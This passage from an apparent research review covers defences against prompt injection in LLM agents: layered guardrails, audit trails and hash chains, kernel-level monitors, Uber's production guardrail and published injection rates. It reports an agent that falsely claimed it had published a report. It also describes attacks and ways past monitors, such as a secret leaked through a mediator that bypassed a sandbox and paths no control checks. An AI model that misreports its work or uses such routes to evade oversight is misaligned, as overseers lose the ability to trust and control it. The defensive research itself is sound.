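In several other stacks, one defence provided most or all of the measured security. Bhagwatkar and colleagues took the cleaner that had stopped every AgentDojo attack by itself and added a defence that removes unnecessary private data from the agent's tool calls. With both defences, again no attacks succeeded, but benign utility fell from 74% to 58%. This is close to the 62% expected from the defences' separate losses, so they seem to have interfered with each other much less than those in the heavy stack.

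The second defence might still help against attacks that the cleaner misses. The test couldn't show this because its fixed attacks left the second defence nothing to stop.

*ChannelGuard* (2026) tests one screening rule at six points in a multi-agent system. Removing the first check, on the user's query, raised the success rate of direct attacks almost to the undefended level, while removing other checks made little difference. One would expect this result when every check applies the same rule.

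*ResumeShield* (2026) reports that separating instructions from data stopped all 72 attacks on a simulated résumé screener, even without filters, while the full set of filters without separation did not stop them all. But the simulation assumed that the screening model would not follow instructions in the data, so the result follows partly from that assumption.

Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, got a more favourable result for layering. They tried every combination of an input screen, a step that labels retrieved documents as less trusted, and an output check. The chatbots they tested answer questions from stored documents but do not act as agents.

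| Layers | Attack success rate | Rate if layers were independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | – |
| Best single layer (output check) | 38.6% | – |
| Input screen, labels | 31.5% | 32.1% |
| Input screen, output check | 26.7% | 23.9% |
| Labels, output check | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% |

The last column shows the share of otherwise successful attacks that would get past the full stack if the layers failed independently, calculated by multiplying the shares that got past each layer alone. The full stack let fewer through, perhaps because the layers check different things: the user's query, the retrieved documents and the answer.

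The false alarm rates cast some doubt on these results. The full stack wrongly blocked 4.8% of harmless queries, while the labels and output check without the input screen blocked 7.4%. Adding a screen should not normally reduce false alarms. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the rate fell because fewer attacks reached the output check, but this doesn't explain the drop, since they measured false alarms only on harmless queries. They also tested only fixed attacks, many of them paraphrases of one another, so the test attacks may have resembled those used to train the input screen.

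Layered defences can add little overhead if they rarely intervene. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defences for an agent's memory on ordinary conversations without attacks. Together they increased token use by 4.5% and caused no detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Two of the four never blocked anything. Bhowmik initially wrapped the defences around each other in a way that cut one off from the memory store, and it crashed on every question until Bhowmik fixed the problem.

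### What removing a layer measures

All these comparisons depend on what happens when a tester removes a defence. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) shows that this test can be misleading when only some inputs reach the removed layer. Its gateway handles clear cases with lightweight checks and sends the borderline ones, about 7,500 of 25,000 inputs, to a classifier.

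Switching off the same classifier changed 674 decisions when the gateway treated borderline inputs as allowed and passed them to its later checks, 135 when it left them unresolved, and 12 when it used its normal fallback, which treats them as attacks.

The researchers then kept the classifier in place but forced it to give the same verdict every time. This showed that its verdicts could affect at most 152 decisions, all on attacks, because other rules blocked everything else regardless. Replacing it with Prompt Guard 2, a much better classifier, changed only 16 decisions. Putting Prompt Guard 2 at an earlier stage, where it helped decide which inputs to send on, changed 1,015 decisions.

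This problem affects Chen and colleagues' comparisons less, because their stacks generally don't reserve a defence for borderline cases. Still, each of their figures applies to a defence in only one position. Adding CommandSans at the end of one stack reduced the number of completed tasks by 21, but the loss might be far smaller elsewhere.

### When a combination weakens security

Adding guardrails can also make an agent less secure. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tests agents that operate a simulated control room. With GPT-5.4 mini, a full set of guardrails lowered the attack success rate by 11 to 17 percentage points. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the same guardrails raised it by about 10 points. The paper suggests that Haiku wrote more of its harmful messages as ordinary prose, which the guardrails could not classify. This could explain why the guardrails didn't help, but not why attacks succeeded more often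 with them than without them.

The cause is clearer in an experiment on a coding agent that has to upload a status report. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) combined a guard, which checks proposed tool calls, with a sandbox that has no network access. Since the sandbox would block every upload, they added a mediator, a program outside the sandbox that sends requests approved by the guard. The table shows results from their larger set of tasks.

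| Set-up | Attacked runs with harm | Unattacked tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a check for secrets | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The guard checked where a request was going but not what it contained. When planted text led the agent to include a secret in a message to the approved service, the guard approved the message and the mediator sent it. The sandbox blocked all direct uploads from the agent, but messages sent through the mediator bypassed it. Multiplying the layers' miss rates assumes that every layer can still block an attack, and here the sandbox couldn't.

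A check for known secrets reduced the leaks but missed a secret in a form it didn't recognise. Both remaining leaks came from repeated runs of one task, and the researchers used a single small model and tasks they had written themselves. The experiment shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how common it is.

In a later test, Singh and Srinivasa allowed the mediator to send only a few exact messages. This blocked both attacks. It also blocked both genuine reports, because the agent had written a line break in a different notation. After each of these four refusals, the agent claimed that it had published the report, but the dispatch records and the receiving service's empty log showed that it hadn't. A version that accepted several notations let the genuine reports through and still blocked the attacks.

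## What audit trails record, and how they have been tested

Singh and Srinivasa exposed their agent's false claims by comparing them with records kept outside the agent. An audit trail makes such comparisons possible. It has three uses: recording each call and decision, tracing which input influenced which action, and reviewing a run for violations. A system may do one of these well and the others badly. For example, a log may list every payment without showing where the account numbers came from.

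### The fields of a useful record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that an auditor must be able to answer five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a recorder built for this purpose, with eight fields per event. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve fields. The table combines the main fields and fills them in for version B of the invoice attack, where the account ending 4471 is the thief's.

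| Field | Example entry for the payment |
|---|---|
| Time and position | 14:02:10, run 318, record 6 |
| Who acted for whom | User, agent, payment tool |
| User's request | Pay the plumber's invoice |
| Proposed call | Pay £200 to the account ending 4471 |
| Source of each value | Both from the email in record 3, outside sender |
| Policy decision | Allowed: below the £500 limit, policy version 12 |
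| Human approval | None required |
| Call executed | Same as proposed |
| Effect | Bank accepted the payment; balance fell from £1,240 to £1,040 |
| Software | Versions of the agent and the payment tool |

Every entry is accurate, and none shows a violation. A reviewer can at least see from the source field that the account number came from an outsider's email and needs checking against another record.

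A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If payments to new accounts need approval but the log has no approval field, nobody can tell from the log whether a payment complied, however many events it contains. A log also needs context. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a log records that an agent sent an email, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version, so the reviewer can't tell whether the agent was getting around the block.

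Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one guardrail decision. A text search returned that decision along with 78 irrelevant matches, while a search by field returned only the decision. They wrote both the incident and the queries, so the test doesn't show how much time investigators would save. Their recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because it may contain private information and some providers may forbid logging it.

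### How a hash chain exposes later changes

Someone who wants to hide the theft could edit the log. A hash chain makes this detectable. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and even a small change to the data produces a different fingerprint. The chain works as follows:

1. The recorder writes event eᵢ in a fixed format, so that the same event always produces the same bytes.
2. It joins the event to the previous record's hash and computes a new one: hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where ‖ means joining end to end.
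3. It signs the record with a secret key, then stores the event, hash and signature.
4. An auditor later recomputes every hash and checks the signatures with the matching public key.

Suppose the culprit changes the account number in record 6 to the plumber's real one. The record no longer matches its hash, and replacing that hash breaks the link to record 7. The culprit could recompute all the later hashes as well, but if the records are signed, they also need the secret key.

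Bindschaedler and colleagues tested an unsigned chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain detected every reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last event because there was no later record to check it against. Keeping a separate fingerprint of each batch of 100 events made these changes detectable too.

Neither method exposed a fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log, each consistent on its own, and shows them to different auditors. Publishing the batch fingerprints on a public blockchain exposed all ten forks, because the second version's fingerprints didn't match the published ones.

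Tamper-evident records seem to be rare. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works related to tracing agents and found little reporting of them.

### What a valid chain can miss

A hash chain protects records after the recorder writes them. It can't reveal an event that the recorder never received, such as a payment through a route that bypasses the recorder. It also can't correct a record that was false from the start. An attacker who takes over the machine can add false entries with valid hashes and signatures. Signing an old log doesn't show whether anyone changed it before the signing.

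Records can also disappear without an attacker. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a $450 refund just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of records. The remaining chain still passes verification, so nothing shows that a record is missing.

Shaw tested a system that saves each decision about a tool call before it answers the agent program. If the system can't save the decision, it returns an error, and a program set to "fail closed" refuses the call. Shaw made 155,946 requests over 70 runs while injecting 13 kinds of fault, including crashes and a full disk. A separate checker found that no answer the client had received was missing from the log. In a deliberately weakened version, the database confirmed each record before writing it to disk. Five crashes then lost seven decisions the client had already received, but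 every chain still passed verification.

A recorded decision does not prove that the call ran. In the main test, 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second deadline, when a fail-closed program would already have refused the call. An auditor who finds a payment marked "allowed" therefore still needs the bank's confirmation that it was made.

### Aegis, which blocks and records calls

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) introduced Aegis, a system that checks each tool call before it runs and adds a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. In April 2026, Nian and colleagues, who include two of the system's three developers, cited Aegis's results as evidence that auditable agents are practical.

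Aegis's perfect score on the 48 attacks shows that its patterns work on familiar cases, but it is weak evidence about new attacks or those written to avoid the patterns. Yuan and colleagues took the attacks from documented techniques, which are also what Aegis's 22 fixed patterns search for. The set has very few attacks of some kinds, including only two that send data outside. Even if the 48 were a random sample of real attacks, a perfect score would still be compatible with a miss rate of about 6%.

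The false positive rate may not apply to other agents either. All six false positives came from one pattern, which flagged ordinary database queries containing "or" as attacks. An agent that often makes such queries would have more false positives, and one that never uses a database might have fewer.

Neither figure measures how well the audit trail works. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on their own tools and have not demonstrated a complete audit, from the records to a verdict. In version B, the patterns would probably let the payment through, and a reviewer reading the record would still have to recognise the account number as wrong.

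### Rules that cover a whole run

Reviewing can be partly automated. In October 2026, Kekatos and colleagues applied rules to AgentDojo's published recordings of GPT-4o, without running the agent again. Their general payment rule flagged any payment without an earlier approval. The recordings contain no approvals, so the rule flagged every payment, which a check on a single call could also have done.

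A second rule used the run's history, flagging a payment only if the account had not appeared earlier in the run as a sender or recipient in the user's account data. The researchers tested a similar pair of rules for sending information.

| Domain | Rule | Successful attacks detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking | Payment to an account not seen in earlier account data | 70.0% | 24.0% |
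| Workspace | Anything sent or shared | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Workspace | Email to an address not seen in earlier directory data | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The history rules detected slightly fewer attacks because they flag only some of the actions that the simpler rules flag, but they also raised fewer false alarms. The banking figures come from only 25 harmless runs, of which the history rule flagged 6 and the simpler rule flagged 11. Across 700 harmless banking runs with many models, checking the history removed 75 false alarms.

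The payment rule would catch version B, because the thief's account number appears only in the email. It would also flag genuine payments to a new plumber, and to a familiar one if the agent had not looked up earlier payments during the same run.

An attacker can try to corrupt the history such a rule relies on. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like an account record, the payment rule accepted 94% of the payments it had previously flagged. They changed the rule to accept an account number only if it came in reply to a lookup the agent had made. None of the planted lines worked against the new version, and its detection and false alarm rates were unchanged. An attacker who could alter the account database itself might still succeed.

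AgentDojo is unsuited to testing rules about approvals and timing. Each run has only one user message, so the user can't approve anything later, and the recordings have no timestamps. In τ-bench's simulated customer-service tasks, the user gives permission before a change in 52.5% of recorded runs. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't be used to measure attack detection.

Another approach is to compare each run with past legitimate ones. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which does this and reportedly stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful injections on AgentDojo and AgentDyn while allowing 95.1% of harmless runs. Agent-Sentry also checks sensitive values with fixed rules and sends unclear cases to an LLM, so these figures don't show how much the comparison with past runs contributed. A further limit on all such methods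 is that a monitor can enforce a rule across several calls only if it observes those calls, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes.

### Tracing causes through long runs

Wang, Zhang and colleagues separate influence from evidential support, because tracing how an input led to an action does not establish that the input justified it. In version B, a trace can show that the account number came from the invoice, but not whether the account belongs to the plumber.

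Long runs make it hard to trace even what influenced an action, because the program around the model keeps rewriting what the model reads. It may summarise old messages, save notes to memory or pass a task to another agent. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an attack that could pass through several of these steps. An agent reads a poisoned web page long enough to trigger a summary, and the summary drops a restriction set by the user. The program then saves some of the page to memory, and a later session acts on it. A log of tool calls would show the harmful action but not the lost restriction or the note in memory.

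In November 2026, they proposed a record for each of eight such transfers. Each record includes the source and trust level of the information, hashes of the text before and after the transfer, and the checks the program made. They tested the proposal on 120 harmless runs and 120 runs with a deliberate fault, such as a dropped restriction or a reused approval. An attribution is correct if it identifies the step where the fault began.

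| What the log records | Faulty runs detected | Correct attributions | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tracing of the run | 28 of 120 | 13 of 120 | 42 of 120 |
| Tool calls only | 20 of 120 | 20 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Transfers, fixed checks only | 110 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Transfers, with model-based checks | 118 of 120 | 118 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

When Shah and Kathrotia removed the links between each piece of information and its source, correct attributions fell from 118 to 58. This supports recording sources as well as calls. The system's high scores are less informative, because the researchers chose six kinds of fault that their records would capture. They also acknowledge that the system needs broader testing with live models.

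Other methods try to infer the links between steps from an ordinary log. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to connect each step with the earlier steps it relied on, mark possible errors, and trace their effects forward. The LLM then chooses the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

The method was tested on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by groups of agents. With three different models, it identified the exact step where the run went wrong in 48.9% to 52.7% of runs. Asking the same models to read the whole log and name the step worked in 14.7% to 17.9% of runs.

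On 300 text runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues' method was right in 76.3% to 80.3% of cases, compared with 68.3% to 71.7% for the simple method. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators planted one error in each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed. This gives a reliable answer key, but planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

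These benchmarks contain ordinary failures, not attacks. Version B could be harder because each step follows sensibly from the one before. The false account number is the cause, but the log may contain nothing that marks it as an error.

### When auditing lowers the risk

A log reduces the harm from an attack only if three things happen. A person or program must detect the violation, someone or something must respond, and the damage must still be reversible. The share of harm that auditing averts is therefore

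P(detected) × P(timely response, given detection) × P(reversible, given both).

Suppose a review detects 70% of fraudulent payments, a reviewer responds in time to half of those, and the bank can still cancel 40% of the payments that get a response. Auditing then prevents only 14% of the losses.

Suppose an agent writes an email containing private data at two o'clock and leaves it in the drafts folder. A reviewer who reads the log at five can delete the draft before the data leaves the account. If the agent instead completes a transfer to a thief at two, an equally careful reviewer with an equally good log may be too late to recover the money, though the log can still help to explain the loss and prevent another one.

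A monitor that runs alongside the agent has a better chance of stopping an attack. In the GPT-4o recordings, Kekatos and colleagues' general rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and at that call in another 17.7%. If every alarm had stopped the agent, up to 70% of these attacks might have failed. But the researchers didn't test this, and the same rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. In version B, the payment is the only harmful call, so a monitor must hold the payment until someone has checked the account.

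Builders can also make more actions reversible, for instance by delaying payments to new accounts for a day. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which holding outside actions for validation reduced irreversible mistakes. But undoing an action may be harder than it looks. In another experiment they cite, the model server kept information from an abandoned part of a run, which changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

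### Storage, privacy and reviewers' time

Basic records take up little space. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder needs 512 bytes per event. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that, at that size, records of a run with a thousand transfers would take up about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. These estimates exclude the full texts that the records refer to. Screenshots from one such run could take up hundreds of megabytes or gigabytes.

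Computing the hashes takes microseconds, but saving each record safely to disk takes longer. In tests of Shaw's system, all run on one laptop, saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. One customer could make about 58 decisions per second before delays became too long.

A log detailed enough for investigating the invoice also contains names, account numbers and private emails. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an operator can show an auditor three of 1,000 events without revealing the rest. This protection fails if someone obtains the key for a whole batch. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that thorough records can conflict with laws that limit the collection of personal data, but they do not resolve the conflict. The EU AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk AI systems, kept for at least six months. Shaw reports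 that a 2026 amendment moved the starting dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

The largest burden of audit trails may be the time people spend reviewing them. A run can have hundreds of steps, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes tracing such runs by hand as prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency. False alarms add to the work. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 payment tasks a month and one of them is a successful attack. At the rates in the banking test, the history rule would flag about 240 harmless runs. If each takes five minutes to check, a reviewer would spend 20 hours a month on false alarms and have a 70% chance of finding the attack.

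## Evidence from deployed systems

A guardrail can block only the actions that pass through it, and a reviewer can find an attack only among logged actions. Benchmarks tend not to show this limit, because in most of them the agent can act only by calling a tool. Deployed agents may also start programs, write files and open network connections in ways that no guardrail checks. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured how much of this activity several existing controls cover.

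### What a control can check from its position

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs need it to open a file, start another program or use the network, so a sensor in the kernel can record most of what an agent does, whatever the agent's own software reports. The guardscope framework runs a fixed set of actions and compares each control's record of what it checked with the kernel sensor's record.

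Each action is "checked" if the control evaluated it, "bypassed" if it took effect without evaluation, or "prevented" if something other than the policy, such as a network filter, blocked it. Before each run, the framework sends one action that the policy must refuse, because a control that is still starting up could otherwise be mistaken for one that misses everything.

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight placements for a control, including the option of having none. Several placements involve a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and the servers that run its tools. The table shows how many of these paths each placement should always check, according to their analysis of the designs.

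| Placement | Paths always checked | What the control can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | Full text of tool requests |
| The same, with direct outside connections blocked | 1 | Full text of tool requests |
| The same, with local tools also behind the gateway | 3 | Full text of tool requests |
| Permission checks in the agent program | 5 | Tool name, values, session |
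| Permission checks and a gateway | 5 | All of the above |
| Policy engine in the agent program | 5 | Values passed to the tool |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses, process history |

Five paths escape every placement above the kernel:

- file and network operations that a tool inside the agent program performs directly
- traffic through a helper program on the same machine
- jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler
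- processes that keep running after the tool call has ended
- requests that a tool server sends back to the agent

No combination of the higher placements checks these paths, so Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining them gives a builder more detail about each action but no more coverage. This holds for the five paths but is too strong as a general rule, because adding a network filter to permission checks can block direct outside connections that those checks never receive. Their analysis is also inconsistent about tools that call other tools. They say a gateway may check such calls, but mark them as unchecked when the same gateway is combined with permission checks.

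A kernel control has far better coverage but provides much less information. It can record that a process contacted an address, but not which tool the agent called or what the message said. It also records unrelated programs on the same machine. In both versions of the invoice attack, the harmful step is an ordinary tool call. A gateway could read the recipient of the forwarded inbox or the thief's account number. A kernel control would record only a connection to the mail server or the bank, which the user's task may need anyway.

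### Fifteen test actions

To check their analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran real products in each placement, including a gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and a kernel control called ActPlane. The workload's 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths. Seven actions were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, read credentials or connected directly to the network. A script replayed the actions without a language model, so every run was the same.

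Permission checks combined with a gateway checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. ActPlane checked only 7 of the 15 actions, missing all seven tool calls and one network action. A kernel control checks an operation only if its developers have attached a check at that point, and ActPlane had none for the eight actions it missed. The 13 paths in the table are therefore the most that a kernel control could cover, not what an existing product covers.

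If the two controls ran together and behaved as they did separately, they would check 14 of the 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues recommend this kind of combination but didn't test it, and few builders seem to use it. The paper classifies existing systems, mostly from their documentation. Gateways are the largest group, and ActPlane is the only control that enforces a policy from the kernel. CaMeL, Progent, NeMo Guardrails and LlamaFirewall are classed as controls inside the agent program. CaMeL's guarantee assumes that every action goes through its interpreter, so it wouldn't cover an agent that could act another way.

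These results measure coverage, not security. An action counts as "checked" if a control evaluated it, even if the control judged it wrongly, so a gateway that approved every payment would still get a full score for payments. The researchers assessed the 11 untested paths only by analysis. The list of paths may also be incomplete, because it came from discussions between the researchers and two AI models and has not been proved complete.

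### Blocking injections from the kernel

Most injections succeed through actions that look normal from the kernel, so a kernel defence needs some way of relating them to the user's request. Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, built one for agents that run commands on Linux. They call it Argus, but it has no connection with Weng and colleagues' ARGUS, which traces the evidence behind tool calls. The kernel defence works like this:

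1. When the user types a request, a language model lists the files and network hosts that the request names, and what the agent may do with each. Ordinary code discards any item that doesn't appear in the user's own words.
2. Small programs in the kernel follow every process that the agent starts. Reading a file or writing in the project folder goes ahead at once. The kernel holds riskier operations, such as sending data or changing files elsewhere.
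3. Fixed rules approve a held operation if it matches the request or the administrator's list of trusted hosts. A second language model judges the rest.
4. If the answer is no, the defence kills only the process responsible. The agent receives an error and can try another way, but after ten such interventions the defence ends the session.

The defence also tracks whether a process has read a stored key or password. Once it has, the process can no longer send data to a host just because that host is on the trusted list. The second model must judge each attempt unless the user named the destination.

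Kashyap and colleagues tested the defence in a virtual machine where agents ran real commands. They tried each attack five times and counted it as successful if it worked at least once. They used separate files or network events to check whether the harm had occurred, so the results did not depend on the defence's own reports. The table covers 111 attacks and leaves out 15 attempts to switch the defence off, none of which disabled it.

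| Agent's model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, kernel defence | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 44.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The paper's figure for GPT-5.1 with the defence is 38.9%, but it includes the 15 attempts to switch the defence off, which the figure without a defence leaves out. The 44.1% here comes from adding up the published results for the 111 attacks included in both figures.

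The defence helped every model and did little harm to ordinary work. Defended agents completed about 98% of their tasks under attack, less than one percentage point below the undefended rate. GLM-5.2 completed nearly all its tasks despite many false alarms, probably because a false alarm blocks one command rather than ending the session. However, the choice of model mattered more than the defence. Claude Opus 4.7 without the defence resisted attacks far better than GPT-5.1 with it.

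Results also varied by type of attack. With GPT-5.1, the defence stopped all 15 attacks that tried to run the attacker's commands, but only 3 of 15 that used search results to redirect information. Many tasks normally involve searching and sending web requests, so the fixed rules provide little basis for identifying these attacks, and the decision again depends on a language model.

Attackers who know the policy remain a problem. Six attacks targeted the defence's rules for approving connections. With GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2, three of the six succeeded both with and without the defence. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the defence increased successes from two to three. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model with which the defence reduced successes, from three to none. Six attacks are too few to estimate a rate, but the results don't suggest that moving a check into the kernel solves the problem of adaptive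 attacks.

Kashyap and colleagues also compared their kernel defence with CaMeL on GPT-5.1, using all 126 attacks. Attacks succeeded 45.2% of the time against CaMeL and 38.9% of the time against the kernel defence. CaMeL completed 77.0% of tasks and the kernel defence completed 98.2%. CaMeL's attack success rate is surprising because no attack succeeded against it in several tests on AgentDojo. Fifteen of the 126 attacks placed the harmful instruction in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design, but these could explain at most 15 of the roughly 57 attacks that succeeded. The others may be due more to how the researchers adapted CaMeL to an agent that runs shell commands than to CaMeL's design.

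The defence works only on Linux and follows only one agent's processes, so it can't connect the steps of an attack that passes between separate agents. Kashyap and colleagues also exclude attacks that use only authorised operations, such as writing false content into a file the user asked the agent to edit. Version B is an attack of this kind.

### A guardrail in daily use at Uber

Both studies ran on test machines, and figures from working services are much rarer. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe in *Persona Guardrail* a guardrail that Uber runs in front of several customer-facing agents. They report that in production it wrongly blocks less than 1% of the time and wrongly allows less than 2% of the time.

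The guardrail compares each message with a written list of things the agent should do. A ride-booking agent, for example, should refuse to give medical advice. One language model checks the customer's messages before they reach the agent and the agent's replies before they reach the customer. The guardrail does not inspect the tool calls in between, and Pal and colleagues exclude indirect prompt injection from the attacks they consider. In version A, it would approve the request to pay the plumber, then check a final answer that might mention only the payment. Its production rates are therefore evidence about running a guardrail at scale, but they provide almost no evidence about defending against planted text.

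Speed strongly influenced Uber's choice of model. A customer waits for both checks, so the company wanted 90% of them to finish within a tenth of a second. The table shows how four of the candidate models performed on one representative production agent.

| Model | Legitimate requests approved | Out-of-scope requests approved | Adversarial requests approved | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 99–100% | 5% | 15% | 95 ms |
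| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 1% | 7% | 150 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 0% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 5% | 11% | 81 ms |

Uber chose the model that approved the most legitimate requests, even though it also approved the most adversarial ones. Qwen3-VL-30B let through half as many attacks but was too slow. The choice is reasonable for a service where nearly all customers are honest, but a benchmark based on attack success rate would have ranked a different model first. Improvements to serving later reduced the chosen model's median delay to about 19 to 25 milliseconds in a test on one accelerator.

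The 15% in this table is hard to reconcile with a production rate below 2%. The guardrail's instructions may have improved in the meantime, or real customers may send easier attacks. The denominators may also differ. A rate of 2% of hostile messages would be a very different result from 2% of all messages, and Pal and colleagues give no sample size or breakdown for the production figures.

To find the guardrail's errors, a stronger language model judges a sample of production messages, and people then review its disagreements with the guardrail and a sample of the agreements. This method could miss mistakes that both models make, since reviewers would see them only if those messages were in the sample of agreements. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that accurate models often make the same mistakes.

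The system rejects prompts that exceed a length limit, 2.1% of production prompts, before the model reads them. If most of these are legitimate and the customer gets no answer, more than 1% of legitimate requests fail, so the reported false-block rate presumably excludes these rejections.

Pal and colleagues tested lists of permitted and forbidden topics, separately and together, on their own benchmark of requests and replies. A refined list of permitted topics missed 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate ones. A list of forbidden topics alone missed 49.0%, mainly because it couldn't cover in advance the harmless requests that had nothing to do with the agent's job. Using both lists cut the misses to 2.0% but raised wrongful blocks to 8.2%.

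Uber also tests every change to these lists, first in "shadow mode", where the new version records decisions about real traffic without enforcing them. After human review, the new version applies to a limited share of traffic, and operators can restore the old one if something goes wrong. Any builder could use the same procedure to measure a guardrail's false alarms on real work before it starts interrupting that work.

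### Injection rates that developers publish

Model developers have more data about prompt injections than anyone else, and some publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards are unusually detailed. VentureBeat reports that the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, breaks down results by setting, number of attempts and whether Anthropic's added safeguards were on.

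Attack success varied greatly by setting. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without the safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

If each attack attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 98% chance of at least one success. But over a fifth of the cases withstood 200 attempts, so some situations must be much easier to attack than others. The final attack success rates, 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, match 11 and 8 out of 14 cases. If the test had only 14 cases, the safeguards protected just three more of them, and their true effect is very uncertain.

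Newer models did much better. The table combines single-attempt results from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, with results for Claude Opus 5 from The Decoder. Anthropic published all of these results. The security company Gray Swan supplied one of the benchmarks.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, extended reasoning | 1 | 17.8% |
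| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Computer use, extended reasoning | 1 | 12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use, extended reasoning | 1 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

A single attack on a computer-use agent was about 40 times less likely to succeed with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6. The safeguards around Opus 4.6 reduced successes after 200 attempts by only about a quarter. These figures measure different things, but they suggest, as do the kernel tests, that changing the model can do more than adding guardrails to a weak one.

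In web browsing, one of 148 attacks succeeded against Mythos Preview without safeguards, and no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were independent and resembled real attacks. An agent that reads thousands of hostile pages could therefore still fail regularly. Ignoring every planted instruction would not stop version B either.

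None of these models is Anthropic's newest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two successors on 9 November.

OpenAI also reports improvement, describing GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. This helps a builder choose between the two models, but it doesn't give the rates at which attacks succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. The second result matters more for an agent that reads email.

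Developers decide which attacks to run, how many attempts to allow and which results to publish. A company could have described Opus 4.6 as immune to injection by publishing only the coding result. Comparisons with competitors need similar care. On another benchmark in the Mythos Preview card, the attack success rate after 100 attempts was 4.8% against that model and 75.6% against one of Google's Gemini models. The gap is too large to dismiss, but Anthropic chose to publish the comparison, and a developer is likely to have prepared its own model more carefully for a benchmark it uses regularly.

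### What disclosed failures reveal about layers

Incidents show how defences fail outside planned tests, but not what share of attacks succeed. Outsiders rarely know how many attacks a product has faced, companies seldom report the ones they block, and some successful attacks go unnoticed. A product with several disclosed flaws may be less secure than its rivals, or it may attract more researchers.

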